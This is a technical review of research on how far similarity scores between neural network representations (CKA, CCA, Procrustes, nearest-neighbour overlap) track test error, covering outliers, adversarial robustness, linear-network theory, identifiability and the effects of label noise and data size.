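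Entrants in the other track had to submit 1,000 images on which the models would disagree. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the winning entry, used only images of dogs and their wild relatives, and lowered the average CKA to about 0.45. That figure overstates the effect of removing categories, because the winners also searched 6,250 such images for those on which 25 test models disagreed most.

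*Dogs aren't Cars* attributes the first result to limited capacity. Small networks cannot fit idiosyncratic features, so they rely on the category structure that any competent classifier learns. This nearly reverses the capacity argument by Huh and colleagues, in which large networks align because they come closer to the best representation. It also conflicts with the width experiment by Morcos and colleagues, in which the narrowest networks aligned least.

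The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The width experiment varied one design on one dataset, while models in a large public collection differ in many ways at once. The search also found only the 20 models most similar to one another, which is weak evidence of how agreement changes with capacity across all 141. The winning set includes VGG-11, an old network with more than 100 million weights, so "low capacity" describes the set only loosely. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, a rival entry that reached 0.729, credits similar architecture instead. Neither entry varied capacity while holding the rest fixed, or compared the chosen models' accuracies. Still, small networks are usually less accurate than large ones, so the result is some evidence against treating the highest CKA in a mixed collection as a sign of the best models.

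### One input can decide the score

CKA also gives great weight to outliers. If two unrelated networks have representations of 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, at a distance of about 1 from the mean, their CKA is about 0.10, the chance baseline. Giving each network an extra neuron that outputs 30 for one input, the same one in both networks, and zero for all the others raises their CKA to 0.99. If the next layer ignores the extra neuron, neither network's answers change.

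Calibrating the score by shuffling does not correct this. After a shuffle, the odd input almost never lines up with itself, so the threshold stays close to zero and the calibrated score stays close to 0.99. The nearest-neighbour score barely changes because it weights every input equally.

The same trick can lower the score: adding the extra neuron to only one of two identical networks reduces their CKA from 1 to about 0.12. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) changed the CKA of trained networks without much changing the networks' behaviour. A high or low CKA value alone is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform.

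### Robust networks agree more and make more mistakes

Adversarial training provides a case in which the agreement looks real and ordinary accuracy still falls. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image in order to cause a mistake. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and its label $y$, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

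where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a more robust network, usually at some cost in accuracy on unaltered images.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that networks of different architectures grew more alike as they became more robust. They had set out to correct another source of inflated similarity scores, which is that different features often appear in the same image. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks score as similar despite using different features. They could disagree on a photograph that shows only the face.

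To find out which features a network uses, the researchers start with an unrelated picture, such as a toucan, and adjust its pixels until the network represents it almost as it represents a given picture of a cat. For the network that relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, in which the network that relies on ears does not detect a cat. Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on these inverted images. Much of the similarity between ordinary classifiers thus came from features that tend to occur together in photographs. Robust networks were more similar to each other than ordinary ones, even on inverted images.

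Other studies report the same pattern. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, applied a closely related method to ResNet and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training made the two architectures' representations more similar. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training also made layers more similar across training schemes, including contrastive ones.

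Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) ran the most thorough later test in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They compared seven ImageNet architectures at several levels of robustness, using CKA, Procrustes distance, nearest-neighbour overlap and a measure based on topology. More robust networks were more similar to each other on all four measures, so the result isn't an artefact of CKA.

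Accuracy on ordinary images fell as similarity rose. Averaged over the seven architectures, it dropped from 75.6% without adversarial training to 63.0% at the highest level, with individual architectures losing between 8 and 17 percentage points. ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 62.8%. If agreement alone predicted test error, the robust networks should have been more accurate.

The robust networks generalise better than standard ones to attacked images, though worse to ordinary photographs. Under even the weakest attack, the standard ResNet-50 classified only 26% of images correctly, while the most robust version classified 59% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training seems to rule out many of the features that standard networks use, including some that are useful on ordinary photographs, and so to leave different architectures with more similar features.

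With ordinary images, however, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The trend was consistent on all three datasets with inverted images.

The more similar representations did not lead to more similar answers either. As robustness rose, pairs of networks gave the same label to fewer ordinary ImageNet photographs. Lower accuracy leaves more room for disagreement, but Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found considerably less agreement than the networks' accuracies allowed. Three of their four similarity measures even gave higher scores on the images that the networks labelled differently.

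The disagreement seems to come from the last layer. When the researchers replaced it with a newly trained linear classifier and left the rest of each robust network unchanged, the networks agreed on more labels, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. The representations were similar enough to allow similar answers, but the original classifiers used them differently.

### Failures that the scores miss

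A score can also be high because the measure is insensitive to the difference that matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this by deleting directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the representation varies least. They measured how many directions they could delete before the reduced representation scored as less similar to the original than the representation from a copy trained from another seed.

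CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews from the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the damage when about 85% of directions had been removed and accuracy was 70%, and projection-weighted CCA when about 55% had been removed and accuracy was 75%. However, CCA is also sensitive to the random seed used in training. It scored the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

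CKA can miss differences that affect generalisation because it gives more weight to directions with high variance, and the information that a classifier needs may lie along directions with little variance. The same weighting explains why CKA emphasises categories.

Ding and colleagues then examined out-of-distribution accuracy in 100 BERT models that other researchers had trained further, from different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, a test that includes pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A model that has learned to predict "follows" whenever the words overlap will fail on such pairs.

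The researchers took the model with the best HANS accuracy as a reference, measured every other model's distance from it on ordinary sentences, and correlated these distances with the gaps in accuracy. They did the same for two other language tests, with 100 smaller BERT models, and for corrupted photographs, with 100 small ResNets. A good measure should give a high rank correlation:

| Out-of-distribution test | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
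|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS result is some of the better evidence for a link between agreement and generalisation. The models share an architecture, a starting point and a training set, so differences in size or data can't explain it, and the distances were measured only on ordinary sentences. But the researchers had to know which model did best on HANS to choose the reference, and that requires the labelled test data that agreement was supposed to replace.

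They also chose the best model as the reference because a poor model may be far from the good ones and even further from other poor models that make different mistakes. If so, closeness to a good model suggests that a network generalises well, but closeness between two models of unknown quality is much weaker evidence.

The measures did little or no better than chance on the other three tests. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy varied less on those tests than on HANS, which makes differences harder to detect. They may well be right, but someone choosing among otherwise similar models would need to detect small differences.

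Bo and colleagues tested whether models with similar representations also gave similar answers, right or wrong, across 20 image datasets, many of them out of distribution. The correlation was 0.70 when they measured representational similarity with Procrustes distance and 0.66 with CKA, but only 0.30 with linear predictivity and 0.22 with CCA. Their models included networks with random weights, which makes them easier to tell apart than 100 copies of one network. CKA can evidently distinguish very different models but still fail to distinguish similar ones.

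Linear predictivity barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, even though this is an easy case, because a regression on a trained network's activations can reproduce those of an untrained network quite well. Two networks can therefore score highly on this measure even if one of them has learned nothing.

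## Can networks with the same test error have different representations?

Neither a high similarity score nor low error guarantees the other. Morcos and colleagues' finding that classifiers with similar accuracy clustered by learning rate already suggested this, and one can prove it for a simple kind of network.

### Stretching a hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which compute

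$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h.$$

Here $x$ is an input, $h=W_1x$ is its representation in the hidden layer and $\hat y=W_2h$ is the output. Let $Q$ be any invertible matrix. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation from $h$ to $Qh$ but not the output, since $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x=W_2W_1x$. This is true for every input, so the network's error stays the same on any data, including the test set.

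If $Q$ is a rotation, CKA doesn't change either, but $Q$ can also stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the inputs are plus and minus each of $d$ unit directions, and the hidden layer simply copies them. Multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$. If $X$ is the original matrix of activations, the new one is $Y=XD$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries $s,1,\dots,1$. Since $X^{\top}X=2I$, the CKA between the old and new representations is

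$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert 2D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert 2I\rVert_F\,\lVert 2D^2\rVert_F}=\frac{s^2+d-1}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{s^4+d-1}}.$$

The stretch does not change the test error, but it does change CKA. With two directions and a tenfold stretch, CKA is about 0.71. As the stretch grows, CKA tends to $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ directions, which is also about 0.71 for two directions but only 0.1 for 100.

CCA and linear predictivity both stay at 1, because a linear map turns either representation into the other. The nearest-neighbour score can change. With two directions, each input on the unstretched axis is at first 1.4 away from the inputs on the other axis and 2 away from its own opposite. After the stretch, the inputs on the other axis are about 10 away, so its opposite becomes its nearest neighbour. Scaling every representation to length one, as Huh and colleagues do, undoes the stretch here, but it would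 not if the inputs mixed the two directions.

We can just as easily change the outputs without changing the representation. Reversing the sign of every weight in $W_2$ gives every output the wrong sign but leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so any measure of agreement still gives a perfect score.

### Task-specific and task-agnostic representations

Infinitely many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible training error. Braun and colleagues describe four families of these pairs, defined by what else the weights minimise. The first family contains the other three. In the table, $H$ is the matrix of hidden activations for all the training inputs.

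| Family | What it minimises besides training error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | $\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Yes |

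A representation is task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The last two families rule out arbitrary stretching, because a stretch makes the hidden activations larger and the readout weights $W_2$ smaller, and only one balance between them gives the smallest total. Only rotations and reflections are still possible, since they don't change the total, and CKA ignores them.

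Even two task-specific networks that compute the same function can have different representations if they belong to different families of solutions. The similarity matrix follows the similarities between the targets in minimum representation-norm solutions, but it also reflects similarities between the inputs in minimum weight-norm solutions. The two families coincide only in special cases, such as when the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

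Task-agnostic networks have much more freedom, because their hidden layers can carry information about the inputs that the task doesn't need, provided the readout weights cancel it. The researchers used a task with 16 items, each with 31 yes-or-no labels that place it in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights that solved the task and also made the table of hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but that structure did not reflect the hierarchy.

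They also let small networks drift at random within three of the families and compared their hidden layers as they drifted. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices stayed constant if both networks were task-specific. If either was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function.

Linear predictivity depended mainly on the families being compared and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. The simulation exaggerates this pattern because it used only four inputs. If a hidden layer represents four inputs by linearly independent vectors, a linear regression on that layer can predict anything about them. But the pattern isn't specific to this simulation, because a layer that discards some information can't be used to predict one that keeps it.

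### What makes a representation task-specific

Braun and colleagues found that a network doesn't need a task-specific representation to generalise best. They considered all the networks that fit one dataset as well as possible and asked which of them have the lowest error on a second dataset, whether or not it comes from the same source. Achieving the lowest error constrains what the product $W_2W_1$ does with input directions that were absent from the first dataset. It doesn't constrain how the product is factored into $W_1$ and $W_2$, so the best solutions include task-agnostic ones.

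They conclude that observing the hidden layer gives no information about error on the second dataset. That is true of the set of all solutions, but training may reach some solutions far more often than others. If the solutions it tends to reach have a typical representation and a typical error, the hidden layer could still give information about that error in practice.

Robustness to noisy inputs does not require a task-specific representation either. Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in the inputs adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ to the expected loss. This term again depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so every least-squares solution is equally robust, including the task-agnostic ones.

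Noise in the weights is different. If the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\Big)+\text{constant},$$

where $P$ is the number of training inputs. Errors in the readout weights matter more when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer matter more when the readout weights are large. Only minimum representation-norm solutions make the sum as small as possible, so robustness to noise in the weights does require a task-specific representation.

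Suppose the task in the two-direction stretching example is to reproduce the input. A tenfold stretch then raises the bracketed sum from 6 to about 203. The stretched network has the same test error as the original, but small changes to its weights increase its error far more. In these networks, agreement is a better sign of robustness to weight changes than of low test error. This also suggests how a preference for flat minima could make networks agree without making them more accurate.

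### Elephants in a digit classifier

Most networks are not linear, and with a ReLU between the layers, $Q$ can no longer be just any invertible matrix. Braun and colleagues therefore tested how much freedom remains in a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons. They trained it from small starting weights to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, and its similarity matrix reflected the ten digits.

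They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. Throughout, they required the network to predict the same digit as before for every training image. They fixed only the predictions on training images, so the result doesn't prove that test error stayed the same.

Other changes keep the network's function the same. They include scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down, adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero, duplicating neurons while halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and changing how the first layer responds to input directions that never occur in the training data. Using changes like these, the researchers again produced a similarity matrix that did not reflect the task.

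They applied each of the four changes to networks trained from eight seeds, and the results matched the linear theory. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered responses to unseen directions, while weight noise harmed those with rescaled, added or duplicated neurons. Duplication did less harm than rescaling or adding neurons because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

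### The solutions that training finds

These solutions exist, but training may never find them. For example, a digit classifier doesn't form a picture of elephants by accident. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about how a network reaches its solution, and they acknowledge that gradient descent may favour solutions with small norms.

The size of the starting weights affects the representation a network learns. If they are small, the hidden layer contains little at first, so training produces most of what it contains at the end. This tends to make the representation task-specific, as it did in the digit classifier. A network with large starting weights can fit the data while barely changing its hidden layer, which then keeps much of its random starting arrangement.

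The strongest version of this reply is Ziyin and Chuang's proof that SGD selects perfectly aligned networks, though it applies only to linear networks. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) also reports a supporting experiment, in which two deep linear networks were trained on MNIST images, with a different random transformation applied to the images for each network. Every layer of one network became aligned with every layer of the other.

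But training doesn't always favour the same solution. Ziyin and Chuang note that the gradient penalty implicit in SGD balances the gradients of neighbouring layers, while weight decay balances the sizes of their weights, and that these two effects often conflict. Two networks could therefore compute the same function with task-specific representations that still differ because their developers used different amounts of weight decay.

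### Ten networks with nearly the same accuracy

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) examined how much similarly accurate networks differ after ordinary training. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights and keeping even the order of the training images the same. The networks classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly.

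For each layer, the researchers took 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and computed the distance between the representations of every pair. They then squared the correlation between two networks' tables of distances to get the share of variance the tables have in common. The first layers were very similar. By the last layer, the shared variance had fallen to 44%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. Networks trained on separate images of the same classes differed by a comparable amount.

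The result varied with the architecture and the distance measure. In a second CIFAR-10 architecture, the shared variance fell only to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the shared variance was 62% at its lowest and 84% in the layer before the output. These figures are based on correlation distances. With straight-line distances, the 44% became 74%.

The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within the same class. When the researchers averaged the representations of each class and compared the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance in the last layer, so they arranged the classes similarly. This makes sense because a classifier has to separate frogs from trucks, but its training doesn't specify which frogs should be close together. Two networks can therefore arrange the frogs differently and still be equally accurate.

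The ten accuracies were too close together to test whether more accurate networks agree more. Two further experiments bear on that question, with opposite results. In the first, which followed the networks through training, agreement in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the data and then fell as test accuracy rose (correlation −0.91).

In the second, Mehrer and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Moderate dropout improved both test accuracy and agreement, which reached about 65% shared variance when each neuron had a 60% chance of being switched off. Higher dropout reduced agreement, partly because the networks arranged the classes less similarly. So even within one architecture, agreement can rise or fall as accuracy improves, depending on what causes the improvement.

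### When matching outputs imply matching representations

Equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. But if two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under some conditions the representations in their last hidden layers must match. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems because they establish how far a model's outputs identify what is inside it.

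*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* considers models that give label $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation of input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector that stands for label $y$. Many classifiers and language models have this form. Comparing each label with a reference label $y_0$ gives

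$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model gives the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both. With an $m$-dimensional representation and enough varied labels, we can solve $m$ of these equations for $f(x)$. This gives $f(x)=Af'(x)$, where $f'$ is the second model's representation and $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

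The theorem applies only when there are more labels than the representation has dimensions. Language models such as GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens, easily meet this condition, but a ten-class image classifier with hundreds of neurons in its last hidden layer does not. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. Even where it applies, $A$ can stretch some directions more than others, so CKA can be low even though CCA must be 1.

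Two real networks never produce exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less about their representations. The paper proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while no linear map comes close to turning one representation into the other. In the proof, the first model groups images into clusters, one for each label, and the second has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors $g(y)$ makes both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label. The most likely wrong label still differs between the models, but the probabilities of wrong labels are so small that they hardly affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation stayed at about 0.001.

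Trained networks can also have similar test losses but different representations. Two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA correlation was only 0.55. In one network, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other between those of cars and horses. Both networks had a last hidden layer restricted to two dimensions, which makes such rearrangements more likely than in an ordinary network. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical despite the similar test losses.

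A stricter comparison of outputs can guarantee similar representations. It uses logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits are close enough, the mean CCA correlation between their representations must be high, provided the logits vary in as many directions as the representation has. Comparing logits captures differences between unlikely labels that the KL divergence almost ignores.

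A small KL divergence does limit the distance between logits if neither model gives any label a probability below some $\tau$:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

But this limit is too loose to be useful. With $\tau=0.001$ and a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows a squared logit distance of about 1,900. Nielsen and colleagues report that, in practice, a network trained to imitate another's probabilities can match the original's predictions while losing information that a linear classifier could read from the original's representation.

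Equal test error constrains networks' representations less than near-identical output probabilities do, because test error depends only on how often, or how badly, a network is wrong. So if near-identical probabilities don't guarantee similar representations, equal test error doesn't either.

### Easy features take up more room

A network's representation can also be misleading about what the network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new inputs.

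In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, although both mattered equally to the task. The network still used the hard feature, since shifting the activations along that feature's direction changed the network's answer about the hard feature but not its answer about the easy one.

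This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". No linear map turns the intermediate results of one method into those of the other. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have representations that differ by more than the stretches and rotations possible in linear networks.

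Other incidental details also affected how much of the representation a feature took up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In Transformers, features that the model had to output earlier generally took up more. There were exceptions, and with moderate dropout and the Adam training algorithm the bias was slightly reversed.

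These biases can mislead any measure that gives more weight to directions with high variance. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features by correlating their tables of distances. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked much like one trained on the easy feature alone. So a network that has failed to learn a hard feature may still look very similar to one that has learned it.

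Architecture also affects which features dominate a network's representation. The researchers trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. Colour dominated in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add connections that skip over layers, shape dominated, even though the networks learned it most slowly. When each image contained three objects and some questions were about how they were related, both architectures favoured colour and texture over shape. Differences in which feature dominates could lower the agreement between the representations of two architectures that perform the same task equally well.

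Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted version of the right answer, even though the intermediate numbers are designed to look meaningless without the key. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this is usually too slow to be practical, which may be a clue to why real networks use simpler and more similar representations. They offer two explanations for the agreement researchers often find between networks. The networks may mostly agree on the easiest features, whether or not those matter most, or there may be real limits on which representations a learning system can reach.

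How much of a representation a feature takes up matters when someone trains a new classifier on that representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers for a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

The stretched network would have a similar bias. If one freezes its hidden layer and trains a new linear readout by gradient descent, a tenfold stretch makes learning along the stretched direction 100 times as fast. Two networks with the same test error on their original task can therefore perform differently on a new task, especially if the new task has few examples or training stops early.

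## How do label noise and the amount of data separate agreement from error?

Networks trained on few examples, or on examples with wrong labels, make more mistakes on new data. Their representations should also agree less, because each network fits chance features of its own training set. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, varied the noise and the amount of data and concluded that agreement is decoupled from test error. Only some of their evidence depends on the units in which they measured error.

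### A noisy teacher and two students

Their main case is simple enough to solve exactly. A linear rule, called the teacher, generates the targets:

$$y=w^*\cdot x+\varepsilon.$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, each with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The teacher's $d$ weights $w^*$ are random with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The learnable part of the target, $w^*\cdot x$, then has variance $\sigma_w^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\sigma_w^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

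The students are two identical two-layer linear networks. Each trains on its own $n$ examples, with different inputs and noise but the same teacher. Training starts from small random weights and continues until the training error reaches its minimum. Umar and Laio asked how the similarity of the two hidden layers depends on the SNR and on $a=n/d$, the number of examples per input dimension.

Braun and colleagues showed that the hidden layer of such a network can take many forms without any change in the output. Umar and Laio rely on earlier findings that small starting weights lead to a particularly simple form,

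$$h=r\,(z\cdot x),\qquad \hat y=u\,(z\cdot x),$$

where $r$ is a fixed direction of length one, $z$ is a list of $d$ learned weights and $u$ is a single number. However many hidden neurons there are, the layer carries only one number per input, which is the network's output divided by $u$. Representational alignment and functional agreement are therefore almost the same thing in this model. Any gap between agreement and error has to arise because similar outputs need not be correct, as in the earlier argument about bias and variance.

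### Conditional copula entropy

Umar and Laio measure agreement by how well closeness in one representation predicts closeness in the other. Suppose two inputs are very close together in representation A. Find how their distance in representation B ranks among all the distances there, and express the rank as a number $c_B$ between 0 and 1. If the representations are unrelated, $c_B$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If they are aligned, it is nearly always close to 0. The conditional copula entropy measures this concentration:

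$$\mathrm{CCE}(A\to B)=-\lim_{\eta\to0}H(c_B\mid c_A=\eta).$$

Here $c_A$ is the corresponding rank in A, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when the values of $c_B$ are evenly spread and negative when they cluster. The score is therefore 0 for unrelated representations and grows as they align. Like the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, but its value from A to B can differ from its value from B to A.

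In practice, the researchers find each input's nearest neighbour in A and record that neighbour's rank in B. They sort the $N$ ranks into $M\approx\sqrt N$ equal bins and compute $\log M+\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of ranks in bin $i$. With 10,000 test inputs there are 100 bins, so the estimate is at most $\log 100\approx 4.6$.

In the linear networks, each representation is a single weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. The score then depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sums:

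$$\mathrm{CCE}=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2.$$

This formula makes moderate agreement look like almost none. A correlation of 0.5 gives a score of only 0.02, while 0.83 gives 0.25 and 0.99 gives 1.47. The correlation itself is easier to interpret, and Umar and Laio's main theorem gives its value for large networks:

$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{a-1}}, & a>1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{a\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-a}}, & a<1.\end{cases}$$

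Agreement always rises with the SNR, but not always with the amount of data. If there is any noise, agreement falls to zero at $a=1$, however high the SNR. Umar and Laio checked the theory against simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, averaged over 50 repetitions.

### Why agreement collapses where error peaks

The interpolation threshold, the largest amount of training data a model can fit exactly, is at $a=1$. The student has far more than $d$ weights, but it can compute only linear functions of $d$ inputs, so it can fit at most about $d$ noisy examples exactly.

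At the threshold, essentially one linear rule fits all the examples, and it has to fit their noise too. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, trace the resulting errors to directions in which the training inputs barely vary. In their simulation at the threshold, the training inputs' spread along the least-covered direction was about 0.6% of the spread of new inputs. A little noise in the targets then produces a very steep slope along that direction, which causes large errors on new inputs because they vary much more along it.

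More data helps because it covers every direction better. Less data also helps, because many rules then fit the examples exactly and gradient descent from near-zero weights finds the one with the smallest weights. In Rocks and Mehta's examples, the training inputs' spread along the least-covered direction was 0.7 times the new inputs' spread well above the threshold and 1.9 times well below it.

The enormous slopes depend on the noise in each training set, so two students with separate training sets get unrelated slopes. Their agreement collapses where error peaks.

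In double descent, as a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same peak for a fixed model as the training set grows, so adding examples can make predictions worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to variance, the part of the error that shows up as disagreement.

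The linear students' error has no peak if there is no noise in the targets. But *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) proves that in a model with random features, error can grow without limit at the threshold even without label noise, though noise makes it worse. For deep networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), experiments clearly show similar curves, but there is no complete theory yet.

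### Equal errors in unequal units

Umar and Laio's clearest case of decoupling has more examples than input dimensions. If the noise variance is 1, the test error for $a>1$ is

$$E=1+\frac{1}{a-1}=\frac{a}{a-1},$$

which doesn't depend on the SNR. At $a=2$ the error is 2 at every SNR, but $\rho$ is 0.50 at SNR 1 and 0.83 at SNR 5. The students trained at SNR 5 agree much more and appear to generalise no better.

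With the noise variance fixed, raising the SNR from 1 to 5 makes the variance of the learnable part of the targets five times as large. At both SNRs, half of the students' error of 2 is noise that no network could predict. A model that always answers zero has an error above the noise equal to the signal variance, which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) call the null risk in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. The students at SNR 1 do no better than this model, while those at SNR 5 remove four-fifths of its error above the noise.

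We can use the paper's formulas to calculate how agreement relates to error in these units. Let $e$ be the error above the noise floor divided by the signal variance:

$$e=\frac{E-\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_w^2}.$$

For $a>1$, this is $e=1/(\mathrm{SNR}\,(a-1))$, and substituting it into the theorem gives

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e}.$$

Agreement and relative error now determine each other exactly, whatever the SNR and the amount of data. At $a=2$, $e$ is 1 at SNR 1 and 0.2 at SNR 5, so the students that agree more also generalise better. Dividing the whole error by the total variance of the targets, which doesn't require knowing the noise, gives the same ordering, with values of 1 at SNR 1 and 0.33 at SNR 5.

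Umar and Laio also report that, when data is scarce, a higher SNR worsens the error while improving agreement. This result also depends on measuring the error in absolute units. With noise variance 1, the error for $a<1$ is $\mathrm{SNR}(1-a)+1/(1-a)$. At $a=0.5$ it rises from 2.5 at SNR 1 to 4.5 at SNR 5, while $\rho$ rises from 0.17 to 0.36. But if we subtract the noise variance and divide by the signal variance, the error falls from 1.5 to 0.7. If we raise the SNR by reducing the noise instead of increasing the signal, even the absolute error falls at every $a$.

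### What survives when data is scarce

For $a<1$, agreement and error can still diverge after the change of units. The relative error is

$$e=(1-a)+\frac{a}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(1-a)}.$$

The term $1-a$ comes from directions that the training examples don't cover, and the other term comes from fitting noise. More data reduces the first term but increases the second, which grows without limit near the threshold.

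For students at SNR 5, Hastie and colleagues' formula puts the lowest error on this side of the threshold at $a=1-1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$, or about 0.55. By the theorem, agreement is highest at about $a=0.71$. Increasing $a$ from 0.55 to 0.71 therefore slightly raises both agreement $\rho$, from 0.38 to 0.42, and error $e$, from 0.69 to 0.78.

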